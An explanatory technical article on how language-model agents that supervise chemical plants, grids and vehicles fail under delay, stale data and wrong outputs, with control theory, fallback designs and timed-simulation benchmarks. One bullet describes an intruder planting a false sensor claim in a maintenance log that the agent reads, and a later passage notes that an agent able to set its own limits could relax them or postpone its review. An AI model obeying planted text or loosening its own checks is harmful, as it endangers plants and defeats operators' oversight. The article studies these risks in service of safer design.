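# Failure modes of language-model agents that use retrieval and tool calls in real-time control

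## How a language-model agent is connected to a live process

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. By itself it only produces text. A language-model agent (hereafter "agent") is such a model running in a loop. In each round, ordinary software gives the model some information, the model writes out the action it chooses, and the software carries out that action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Since about 2023, engineers have been connecting agents to physical processes such as chemical reactors, power grids, the heating of buildings, and vehicles. Control engineers call any such process the plant. The plant keeps changing while the model writes, so a decision that was right at the start can be wrong by the time a valve moves. A failure mode is a particular way in which an agent connected to a plant goes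 wrong.

Conventional automation handles the situations its designers anticipated. When another kind of fault occurs, an operator reads alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and trends, and decides how to bring the plant to a safe state without shutting it down. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving part of that job to an agent, since much of the knowledge it requires is in documents. Grid dispatchers do comparable work. Their tasks, according to *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a reference framework for agents in energy systems, include deciding which optimisation problem to solve in the current cycle, handling cases that have no solution, and putting switching orders into a safe sequence.

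### The parts of an agent

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness assembles the text that the model reads, interprets the model's output, calls other software and records what has happened so far. The model needs this record because it has no memory between calls, so anything the harness leaves out of the text cannot affect its decision. The text also usually stays fixed once the model starts writing, so a temperature reading that arrives two seconds later has no effect until the harness calls the model again.

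The model acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, typically a tool's name with a few arguments, that makes other software read data, compute something or act. Examples are "read the temperature of tank 1" and "set the inflow to 45". The Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, gives tools and data sources a common format for this exchange. A request that opens a valve looks much like one that fetches a number, but it changes the plant. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) therefore recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and requiring extra checks or a person's consent for irreversible ones.

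Current measurements and events reach the agent through a live feed. Everything else, such as manuals, procedures and maintenance records, comes through retrieval, in which software fetches documents or database records and adds them to the model's input text before the model decides. The software usually selects documents by text similarity. It cuts them into passages, converts each passage and the query into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The score for a query q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). This formula doesn't include dates, so last year's edition of a procedure can score as high as this year's unless the index also stores versions and timestamps and the software uses them, as van Duijn and colleagues advise.

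Retrieval by similarity can also miss connections between parts of a plant. A passage about a failing pump may not mention the interlock, an automatic trip, that depends on the pump and appears in a different drawing. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) instead store plant records as a graph, whose nodes are equipment, operating states, faults and limits, and whose links are the relations between them. Prepared queries follow these links and return a connected set of facts, for example that a fault rules out one route and leaves a bypass pump with particular limits. Somebody has to build and review the graph for each plant, and in the tutorial Vyas and colleagues call this work the dominant cost of deployment.

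A planning module then uses the readings and the documents to work out the steps. This module may be a separate call to the model with its own instructions. In *From Detection to Action*, for example, one call picks a path through the plant's permitted operating states, and a second call turns that path into commands for particular valves and pumps.

### Fast loops, slow loops and deadlines

A setpoint is the target value for an automatic controller, such as 20 °C for a room thermostat. The controller repeatedly measures the process, compares the measurement with the setpoint, and makes adjustments to reduce any difference. This fast, conventional control loop is the inner loop. A slower supervisory loop runs above it, in which a person, an optimisation program or an agent chooses the setpoints, operating modes or limits.

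Most designs place the agent in the supervisory loop. In Du and Chan's (2026) survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, the agent delivers parameters θₖ at time tₖ. Until the next delivery, the inner controller computes the plant's input as u(t) = κ(x(t), θₖ), where x(t) is the plant's current state and κ is the control rule. The inner loop uses fresh measurements, at intervals of milliseconds in Du and Chan's account, while θₖ stays fixed for seconds or minutes. The data used to compute θₖ are also already old at tₖ, by as long as the model took to answer. If a call fails, the previous parameters remain in force. A long enough delay of this sort can destabilise a feedback loop.

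What counts as slow depends on the plant. In the construction robot of *Tripody* (2026), the motor drives correct the speed 5,000 times a second and the electric current 15,000 times, which leaves about 67 microseconds for each current correction. In *Design of PI speed controller of motor drive* (2026), the current loop samples roughly a hundred times faster than the speed loop above it, so the speed loop is designed as if the current followed its command instantly. Higher layers can likewise be designed without accounting for delays in the layer below, as long as that layer is much faster.

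Chemical plants operate on longer timescales. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts the timescale at seconds for the inner loops and at hours or days for choosing economic operating points. In the simulated plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the inner controllers act every 36 seconds, and interlocks halt the process if the reactor exceeds 175 °C or 3,000 kilopascals. For power grids, *Integrated Real-time Economic Dispatch and Optimal Automatic Generation Control* (Sawant, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes one layer that adjusts generators every few seconds to keep the frequency steady, and another that sends them new economic setpoints at intervals of five minutes or more. Zhang and colleagues exclude agents from grid tasks that require a reaction within milliseconds to seconds,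 and see a use for them in decisions that take minutes to days.

A deadline is hard if a late answer counts as a failure, however good the answer is, as in the controller of a car engine. Under a soft deadline, a late answer is still useful but less so, as when an airline's flight-planning software runs a few seconds behind. "Real-time" in this sense means on time, which is different from fast. A controller that usually answers in one second but occasionally takes forty fails a hard ten-second deadline, whatever its average. This makes hard deadlines difficult for language models, whose answers vary in length and therefore in how long they take. In studies of agents, "time pressure" refers to how little time, or how few generated tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), the agent has before the situation changes.

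*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which deals with large research facilities, gives a test for whether an agent is fast enough to steer a process. The whole loop should take at most a tenth of the process's characteristic time. If the process changes within a tenth of a second, the limit is 10 milliseconds, and a slower system can only monitor the process. The factor of ten is a safety margin, so a loop slightly over the limit will not necessarily fail.

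### One decision, second by second

In an invented example, steam heats a tank through which liquid flows, and cold liquid enters at 20 litres a minute. An inner loop adjusts the steam valve to hold the tank at its setpoint of 70 °C. Then the valve sticks half open. It does not respond when the controller signals for less steam, and the temperature climbs by 0.1 °C a second. At 85 °C an interlock will cut off the steam and stop production for the day. At 14:00:00 the tank is at 76 °C, 90 seconds from the cutoff, and an alarm starts the agent.

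| Step | Duration | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors: 76 °C, rising | 2 s | 14:00:02 |
| Retrieve the procedure for a stuck steam valve | 3 s | 14:00:05 |
| Plan: raise the cold inflow to 45 litres a minute | 14 s | 14:00:19 |
| Simulate the plan | 10 s | 14:00:29 |
| Check the result against the plant's limits | 1 s | 14:00:30 |
| Send the command; the inflow rises | 5 s | 14:00:35 |

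Decision time is the time from reading the plant's state to the moment the resulting action takes effect. Here the steps add up to 35 seconds, between the averages of 33 and 41 seconds that Vyas and colleagues measured with two models on a simulated mixing plant. By then the tank has warmed to 79.5 °C. By the rule of ten, a 35-second loop suits a process that takes about six minutes to change much. The tank changes faster than that, so the agent can intervene once but cannot regulate the temperature from moment to moment.

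The simulation runs on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant that software updates with plant data and uses to predict the effects of an action. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, says that a twin supplies an agent with a representation of the plant's current state and services that the agent can call. The simulation includes the delay before a command can take effect, because omitting it would make every plan look better than it is. For the tank, the twin starts from 76 °C, lets the temperature climb during this delay, then applies the larger inflow and predicts a peak of about 80 °C.

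The next step is the gate, a check outside the agent that must approve an action before any software carries it out. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues compare two kinds. A symbolic check tests whether the named valve exists and whether the plant's rules permit the move. It takes almost no time, but it will pass a temperature target that the plant cannot physically reach because its cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation check catches this but takes longer. For power grids, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that the agent may report a figure only if a trusted solver computed it and it has passed verification. Otherwise the system retries a limited number of times or returns a plain failure message.

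When the gate rejects a plan, the harness adds the reason to the text and the model tries again. For the tank, each new attempt repeats the planning, simulation and check, which takes 25 seconds. Two retries bring the total to 85 seconds and a third brings it to 110, which is 20 seconds after the interlock trips. Once the attempts run out, the system switches to a fallback, either a simple, trusted controller or a safe state. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) provides for a conservative control policy or a human operator at this point. The fallback also needs a few seconds, so a sensible designer would allow only one retry for the tank. The interlock makes 90 seconds a hard deadline. If the liquid loses quality with every second of overheating, the deadline is soft before then.

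### Where errors enter

Each step of the tank example gives an error a way in.

- The reading may be old. Suppose the data server froze at 13:59:40 and still shows 76 °C. The tank is then already at 78 °C when the agent starts. The data age, meaning how long ago the information was true of the plant, is 55 seconds when the command takes effect, and the tank has reached 81.5 °C.
- Retrieval may return a superseded procedure. The old edition allows an inflow of 45 litres a minute, but the plant has since fitted a narrower drain and lowered the limit to 35.
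- The outcome of a command may remain unknown. If the connection drops before a confirmation arrives, the agent has no evidence of whether the inflow changed. Sending "set the inflow to 45" again does no harm, whereas sending "raise the inflow by 25" again may double the increase.
- Events may overtake the plan. A technician frees the steam valve at 14:00:15, and twenty seconds later a surge of cold liquid enters a tank that is already cooling.
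- The check may rely on the same wrong data. A twin that starts from the frozen 76 °C predicts a comfortable peak, and the gate approves.
- A message may deceive. An intruder writes in the maintenance log that the sensor reads ten degrees too high, and the model reads this line in the same text as the measurements. Zhang and colleagues warn that written evidence becomes a control channel in this way.

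Several of these errors can end in a silent failure, a wrong result that gives no sign that anything went wrong. The frozen reading is an example, because the gate's approval makes the plan look safer than it is.

### Kinds of evidence

Control theorists calculate how much delay and data loss a feedback loop can tolerate, under assumptions that a real plant only partly meets. Experimenters run simulations that keep running while the model reasons, deliberately give agents outdated readings and documents, or make their tools fail halfway. Larger studies put agents in charge of simulated chemical plants and power grids, sometimes with an attacker who plants false messages. Physical trials and working installations are closest to practice but scarcer. In energy systems, Zhang and colleagues found only a few prototypes, all of which act on a simulator. Simulations can establish that a failure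 occurs and that a remedy reduces it under the test conditions, but operating records are needed to determine how often the failure would occur in a working plant.

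## Control theory: what slow, missing and wrong decisions do to a feedback loop

When sensors, controllers and valves share a communication network, some measurements arrive late, some lose precision on the way, and some never arrive. Control engineers dealt with these problems long before they had language models, and they use the theory of networked control to calculate how much delay, loss and imprecision a feedback loop can tolerate. Du and Chan apply this theory to agents by treating the language model as one more unreliable link in the network.

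### The language model as an unreliable link

In their model, the agent sends the inner controller the parameters θₖ = Λ(Dₖ, cₖ), where Dₖ is data such as measurements and event logs, cₖ is context such as an operator's goals in plain words, and Λ is the language model. The agent sends parameters at irregular times, separated by at least the language model's response time.

The data behind θ keep ageing until the next delivery, so an agent that takes 35 seconds per decision and restarts immediately always acts on data between 35 and 70 seconds old. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a full-size car steered by a large driving model. The model took 1.03 seconds to compute each plan, but the whole path from camera image to finished plan took 1.50 seconds, and a new plan arrived every 1.5 seconds. The image behind the current plan should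 therefore be between 1.5 and 3 seconds old, with a midpoint of 2.25 seconds. The measured median was 2.26 seconds, more than twice the computing time.

Du and Chan match each weakness of the language model with a known network fault:

- Response time acts as a delay.
- A failed or timed-out call acts as a lost packet.
- Output in tokens acts as quantization, which means rounding to a fixed set of values. An agent that can only choose whole degrees picks 70 when 70.4 would be best, and the rounding error never exceeds half a degree.
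- Hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, acts as a disturbance, like a draught in a room with a thermostat. It differs from a lost packet because the wrong value arrives and the controller accepts it.

The mathematics for the first three is well developed, and engineers can calculate the longest delay and the highest rate of random packet loss that a given loop tolerates. The comparison with quantization, though, applies only to the format of the answer. A model that writes 450 instead of 45 adds one character but makes an error far larger than any rounding error. That error belongs with the hallucinations, where the mathematics is weakest.

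### How a late correction makes an error grow

Delay matters even when every decision is sensible. Suppose an agent controls the liquid level in a tank by setting the speed at which the level moves. Let x be the error in the level, in centimetres. The agent sets the speed to K times the measured error, in the direction opposite to the error. With K = 0.02 per second, an error of 1 cm produces a correction of 0.02 cm per second. The agent decides every T seconds, and the speed stays the same until the next decision.

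If each decision took effect at once, the error after each cycle would be x(n+1) = (1 − KT)·x(n). This shrinks as long as KT is below 2, which allows cycles of up to 100 seconds. Now suppose the agent needs the whole cycle to decide, so each action rests on the reading from one cycle earlier:

x(n+1) = x(n) − KT·x(n−1)

Substituting x(n) = zⁿ gives z² − z + KT = 0. When KT exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex, with magnitude √(KT). The error then swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √(KT) each control cycle. The swings die out only if KT is below 1, so the longest tolerable control cycle drops from 100 seconds to 50.

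| Cycles elapsed | 60 s cycle, current reading | 30 s cycle, reading one cycle old | 60 s cycle, reading one cycle old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.44 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 1.91 |

In the last column, the first correction moves the level slightly past its target. The second correction is still based on the original reading of 1 cm, so it lowers the level by another 1.2 cm. From then on, the swings grow by about 10% per cycle. Each decision is correct for the reading it used, so a reviewer who checked the decisions one at a time would find no mistake.

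A missing decision has a similar effect. If the third call fails in the 30-second case, the previous speed stays in force for another cycle and the level reaches −0.8 cm instead of −0.44 cm. If the fourth call fails too, the level reaches −1.4 cm. The deviation is this large because the plant holds the last speed it received. If the agent had supplied a setpoint instead, the inner loop would have kept steering toward the old target using fresh measurements.

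Huang and colleagues analyse this difference for vehicles. Under what they call command hold, the vehicle repeats the last steering and speed commands until new ones arrive. Under plan tracking, a fast controller follows the last planned path while measuring the vehicle's current position. If a held acceleration is wrong by Δa, the vehicle's position is off by ½·Δa·t² after t seconds, so an error of 0.5 m/s² held for two seconds puts it off by one metre. For plan tracking, they prove an upper bound on the extra loss. The bound depends on how much the ideal plan changes during the delay, and it holds if the fast controller steadily reduces deviations from the path.

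Their simulation results agree with the analysis. They tested SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision and language, by holding its last command whenever a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, and the car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera image for bursts of up to three seconds but kept supplying current speed and position, and collision rates stayed near normal. Their comparison on the real car was too small to support firm conclusions. The safety driver took over three times under plan tracking and four times under command hold, and a rater attributed one of the seven takeovers to stale commands.

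Huang and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a real car by deliberately delaying the plans of LTF, a camera-based driving network that is not a language model. With half a second of added delay, the car drove smoothly. With one second, the steering was jerky. With two seconds, the plans in use were typically 3.9 seconds old, the steering wheel swung further and further, up to 220 degrees, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips. Expired plans also contributed, since each plan covered only four seconds and the controller spent 44% of the time holding one that had run out.

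An agent's designer can restore stability without making the agent faster. One way is to make smaller corrections. With a 60-second cycle and old readings, the level in the example settles for any K below 1/60 per second. At K = 1/240 it returns to the target without overshooting, but about a fifth of the error remains after four minutes. Another way is to have the agent use the speed it has already ordered to predict where the level will be when its next command takes effect. A perfect prediction gives the well-behaved results in the first column of the table. The digital twin in the earlier steam-tank example can make this prediction when its simulation includes the delay.

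Prediction can compensate for a delay only when events are foreseeable. Huang and colleagues prove that when the best action depends on disturbances that occur during the delay, further training cannot recover the lost performance. Timed simulations, in which events continue while the model reasons, can test how agents cope with such disturbances.

### From a bounded error to a bounded deviation

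Wrong decisions call for a different tool. A loop is input-to-state stable if two things hold: the effect of its starting point fades, and a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance from its target. For the state x and a disturbance d, this means

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far)

where β shrinks to zero with time, and γ grows with the size of the disturbance and is zero when there is none. Suppose a fast controller without delay now corrects the tank's level, with K = 0.02 as before, while a leak or a surge moves the level by at most 0.01 cm a second. The bound becomes e^(−0.02t)·|x(0)| + 0.01/0.02. After 200 seconds less than 2% of the starting error remains, and from then on the level stays within about half a centimetre of its target, whatever pattern the disturbance follows.

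Du and Chan use this property to argue that an agent can be allowed in a control loop. They write the agent's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error. The plant's deviation is bounded if the inner loop is input-to-state stable with θ*, δ is bounded, and a small change in the parameters θ causes only a proportionally small change in the control input. The bound grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because these conditions would have to be proved for each real system.

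The condition on δ is the furthest from being met. Nobody has established a general bound on a language model's error, and Du and Chan consider this the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A model can be just as confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities do not reveal its error rate. Du and Chan's formula requires only that errors larger than ε be improbable, and it allows for heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Improbable errors still add up over many decisions. If one decision in a thousand exceeds the bound, an agent that decides every minute will exceed it about 1.4 times a day on average. Methods such as conformal prediction, which uses past cases to calibrate when a model should defer instead of answering, limit how often a planner errs, but they do not provide the uniform bound that the argument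 requires.

Inner loops can also fail the stability condition. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, in which the restoring force never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. The system always returns to zero when there is no input, but a constant input of 2 exceeds the restoring force and makes x grow without limit. A reactor whose cooling valve is already fully open has the same problem, because its controller can't increase the cooling any further.

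Sontag's other example is closer to what a supervising agent does. A robot arm can turn and extend, and a standard controller brings it to any fixed target. But some moving targets that stay within a limited range set up a resonance that drives the arm out of control. Neither a test with fixed setpoints nor a check that each new setpoint is within its permitted range would reveal this.

The condition of small, proportional effects fits a temperature setpoint better than a choice of operating mode. One wrong word can switch a plant from "hold" to "drain", with no intermediate mode to limit the damage. Du and Chan note that researchers have done little analysis of how such switches affect stability.

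In the level example, the loop is input-to-state stable with a 60-second cycle and immediate action. Using an old reading changes each movement by KT·(x(n) − x(n−1)). If this change is treated as the agent's error, the error has no fixed bound, because it grows as the level swings more widely and then widens the swings further. An agent that reads the plant is part of a second feedback loop, so its errors are not an outside disturbance. Sontag describes the small-gain condition under which such a combination remains stable. The response around the loop must be weak enough that each pass shrinks the deviation. The model's average accuracy does not show whether this condition holds.

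### A slow supervisor and a trusted fallback

Because nobody can yet certify the language model, the classical remedies rely on other parts of the system for the guarantee. Du and Chan sort systems by how closely the model is coupled to the plant. If the model writes controller code offline, there is time to verify the code fully before it runs. If it supervises a certified inner loop, the loop's stability proof still holds under the conditions above. If it issues motor commands itself, there is almost no formal guarantee. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) uses an agent as a supervisor for a simulated distillation column. The agent proposes setpoints, a rate limiter restricts how fast they may change, and conventional controllers operate the valves. Rate limiters partly address the problem of Sontag's moving targets, though slow movements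 can also excite a slow plant.

A safety filter can protect the inner loop further. One kind uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive while the plant is safe and falls to zero at the limit. The filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep h from falling faster than a maximum rate, which shrinks near the limit. For the tank that trips at 85 °C, h could be 85 minus the temperature, with a maximum fall of 0.02·h per second. The filter then permits warming of 0.1 °C a second at 80 °C but only 0.02 °C a second at 84 °C. It needs a correct model of the tank and a working way to cool it to enforce these rates.

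The Simplex architecture adds a complete second controller. A high-performance controller, which need not be trusted, normally operates the plant. A monitor watches the plant's state and hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the plant can leave its safe region. In the version described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for replacing controllers while a system was running.

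*GURU* (2026) traces the Simplex design to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a variant called Black-Box Simplex protects systems whose main controller cannot be inspected. Most commercial language models fit that description. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex during operation, because testing and verification beforehand cannot anticipate everything.

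The fallback protects the system only if the monitor switches to it early enough. Suppose the steam tank warms by 0.1 °C a second, the fallback needs 5 seconds to act, the temperature rises another 1 °C before it starts to fall, and the sensor may read 0.5 °C too low. The monitor must then switch at 83 °C at the latest. Starting from 76 °C, that leaves 70 seconds, enough for the agent's 35-second first attempt and one 25-second retry. If the readings arrive 20 seconds late, the monitor must switch when the display shows 81 °C, which leaves the agent 50 seconds, too little time for the retry.

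*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists further requirements for such a system's safety case. It must show that the monitor detects hazards in time and that the fallback can keep the plant in its safe region. It must also examine what the two channels share, such as sensors, power supplies and processors. The arrangement fails if a shared sensor gives false readings that both the agent and the monitor rely on. The same problem arises when power-grid gates rely on false data.

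### Calling the model only when something happens

Another remedy for slow decisions is to ask for fewer of them. Under event-triggered control, software calls the agent when the plant has changed enough to need a new decision. Du and Chan give the rule |x(tₖ) − x(t)| ≥ σ·|x(t)|, where x(tₖ) is the state at the last call and x(t) is the current state. With σ = 0.2 and a last state of 10, the next call comes when the state falls to 8.3 or rises to 12.5. *E³-Agent* (2026), an agent that manages AI workloads on small computers near their users, uses triggers because calls at fixed intervals waste money in quiet periods and prompt the agent to react to short-lived noise.

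A badly designed trigger may fire repeatedly around its threshold. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, proves a minimum gap between calls, provided that the monitored signal changes by a limited amount per step. If the signal starts at 1 after a call, moves by at most 0.5 per step and triggers the next call at 5, the gap is at least eight steps. On simulated data on jet-engine wear, the shortest gaps were 1.6 to 2.2 times the proven minimum. Wang leaves hard deadlines out of scope. If a step lasts one second and the agent needs 35 seconds to respond, an eight-step gap means the next event could arrive while the agent is still working on the last one.

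Fewer calls also mean more chances to miss something. Wang considers a trigger that fires when a fast model's estimated probability of a critical event exceeds a threshold. The chance that a given moment is both critical and missed is then at most the threshold plus the worst error in the estimate. With a threshold of 5% and a worst error of 3 percentage points, that is 8%. The 8% is a share of all moments, so if 10% of moments are critical, the trigger could miss 80% of them and stay within the bound. If 5% are critical, it could miss them all. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for rare faults, although a trigger may do much better in practice.

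A frozen sensor is a particular danger here because its reading doesn't change and so never triggers a call. Designers can add a periodic check, ideally one that also examines the data's time stamp. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, software called the agent at each new alarm and otherwise every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between calls.

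### A stable loop follows a dangerous setpoint

Even with all these remedies, a stable inner loop will bring the plant to a dangerous setpoint as reliably as to a safe one.

In one run from the same study, the feed composition of a simulated chemical plant varied at random, which the conventional controllers could handle alone. The language model GLM-5.2 nevertheless diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a 25% production cut and new reactor setpoints, while the conventional controllers kept running beneath it. Together the changes set off a slow oscillation that drained a downstream vessel, and an interlock stopped the plant at hour 16.5. Each change had passed its checks, which for setpoint changes included simulating the next six hours from the plant's exact state. But each check covered only one change, and the shutdown came almost seven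 hours after the last change.

Only three of the study's 156 runs with a language model ended in such a shutdown, all involving the level in that vessel. The study recommends testing sequences of moves instead of single ones. It also recommends comparing the plant's actual response with the predicted one, so that a trusted procedure or an operator can take over when the two differ.

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), runtime filters for automated driving mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible. They do not check whether a high-level command still lets the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A delivery van could pass every local check and still end up without enough charge to return.

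In Du and Chan's model, the agent sets θ, which can include the plant's limits and the thresholds that determine when the next call takes place. An agent with that authority could relax the limit that a filter enforces or postpone its own next review. Fixed outer limits that the agent cannot change would close this gap, but they would still permit any harmful combination of setpoints within them.

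## Timed simulations: the situation changes while the agent reasons

In most tests of agents, the situation does not change until the model has chosen an action. An agent that takes ten minutes to choose can earn the same score as one that takes ten seconds, so these tests measure the quality of decisions but not the consequences of delay.

A timed simulation gives the agent a fixed allowance for reasoning at each step and advances when the allowance runs out. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the software applies a default one. This requires only a small change to the usual program, which lets the agent finish thinking before it advances the simulated world by one step. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of timed simulations called Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

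Wen and colleagues measure the allowance for each step in generated tokens instead of seconds, so that a busy server does not distort the results. On the servers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, each token took about 0.047 seconds, and total running time was almost exactly linear in the number of tokens. The allowances range from 32,000 tokens per step down to 4,000, or from about 25 minutes to 3 minutes at that speed. This is very slow for a video game but close to the pace of a supervisory loop.

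### Slow plans and hasty moves

The gym has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of moving cars and returns to the start after each collision. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and the snake dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, the player makes soup alongside a scripted partner. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked. Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per setting, with four samples of the model's output for each of eight layouts. They rescaled the rewards so that the lowest in any run was 0 and the highest was 1.

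They compared two simple designs. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. This agent reasons for as many steps as it needs and then issues a list of moves. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers after much less reasoning, and has to choose a move in every step. The table shows averages over the three games at medium difficulty. Its last column is for AgileThinker, which combines the two designs.

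| Tokens per step | Time per step at DeepSeek's speed | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 min | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 min | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 min | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 min | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent does best with 25 minutes per step and is almost useless with three. Most of the drop in its score occurs when the budget is cut from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step, so an agent that does well at one pace may fail at twice that pace. The reactive agent's score stays the same at every pace because it always finishes its answer within the step, but it does much worse on harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones, which have longer crossings, more obstacles or a longer kitchen counter.

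One game of Snake illustrates both failures. At step 3, the reactive agent headed for the nearest food and entered a dead end, where a collision three steps later was unavoidable. The planning agent had been reasoning since step 1 and had worked out that this food was a trap and that it could safely wait before eating it. But the default action had kept the snake moving in the meantime. The finished plan started from the snake's old position, so following it drove the snake into a wall.

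A slow agent can fail even when its default action is harmless. Standing still in Overcooked breaks nothing, yet the planning agent scored only 0.02 there at 4,000 tokens per step because it got almost nothing done. Similarly, in a plant whose inner loop holds the last setpoint, a late agent may do no damage itself, but the fault it was supposed to correct continues.

### Using reasoning before it is finished

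Cutting off the reasoning at the limit and making the model answer worked poorly when Wen and colleagues tried it with R1 at 4,000 tokens per move. R1 averaged 0.01 at medium difficulty, against 0.39 for V3. In their records, R1 produced useful moves mainly when its reasoning happened to finish within the limit. When the software cut it off, R1 usually produced no move. A model that reasons at length often tries and rejects several options before settling on one, so the first half of its reasoning may not contain even a rough answer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.29 at medium difficulty and reached 0.82 on the easy version of Overcooked.

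Some models let developers set a reasoning budget in advance, but Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its budget. On Freeway at medium difficulty, it scored 0.93 with 32,000 tokens per step, 0.09 with 8,000 and 0 with 4,000.

AgileThinker keeps the slow model, R1, reasoning continuously and uses its unfinished text. Near the end of each step, the fast model, V3, receives the current game state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the next move. V3's instructions include a warning that R1's text may be out of date. In the program outline published by the Stanford SALT Lab, the designer reserves a fixed part of each step for the fast model. In the Snake game, R1's unfinished text already contained the warning about the trap, and V3 steered towards safer food.

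This combination held up better when the pace increased and when the games got harder. Its average score fell to 0.58 at the fastest pace and to 0.50 on hard games with 8,000 tokens per step. But with 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent did better at Snake, scoring 0.96 against 0.83. AgileThinker also needs tuning. V3 performed poorly with 500 tokens per step and did best with about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked and 5,000 in Freeway.

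Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with steps of six minutes. AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, while the better of the two simple agents scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57. Running two models at once uses more computing power, so the researchers also made the models take turns at the token rate of a single model. The scores changed little, falling in Freeway and Overcooked and rising slightly in Snake, so the advantage comes mostly from dividing the work between two models.

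AgileThinker's advantage disappears when there is too little time. On hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, it averaged 0.55 at 8,000 tokens per step, against 0.42 for the reactive agent. At 4,000 tokens it averaged 0.39, slightly less than the reactive agent, probably because the slow model has written little of use by then. AgileThinker also requires access to the slow model's raw reasoning, which Wen and colleagues say OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide for their commercial models.

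### Training a model against the clock

With AgileThinker, the designer decides how to divide each step between fast and slow thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to make this choice itself. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Snake and of Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road. They hold out one version of each game to test how well the skill transfers.

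Their method makes three changes to ordinary training:

- The game keeps moving during training. Reasoning for too long can lose the game, so the model earns less for it.
- New observations enter the model's text while it reasons. Without them, it may plan around a car that has already moved.
- Time pressure rises gradually. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step. If the final allowance is 50, the software cuts it by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training rounds.

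Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. The scores are shares of the maximum reward, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Training method | Familiar versions: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New version: 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
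| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gradually rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving game brought the largest gain and helped at every pace. Feeding in new observations helped most at 200 tokens per step. Gradually increasing the pressure helped most on the familiar versions at the faster paces, but added only 0.03 on the new version at 50 tokens per step.

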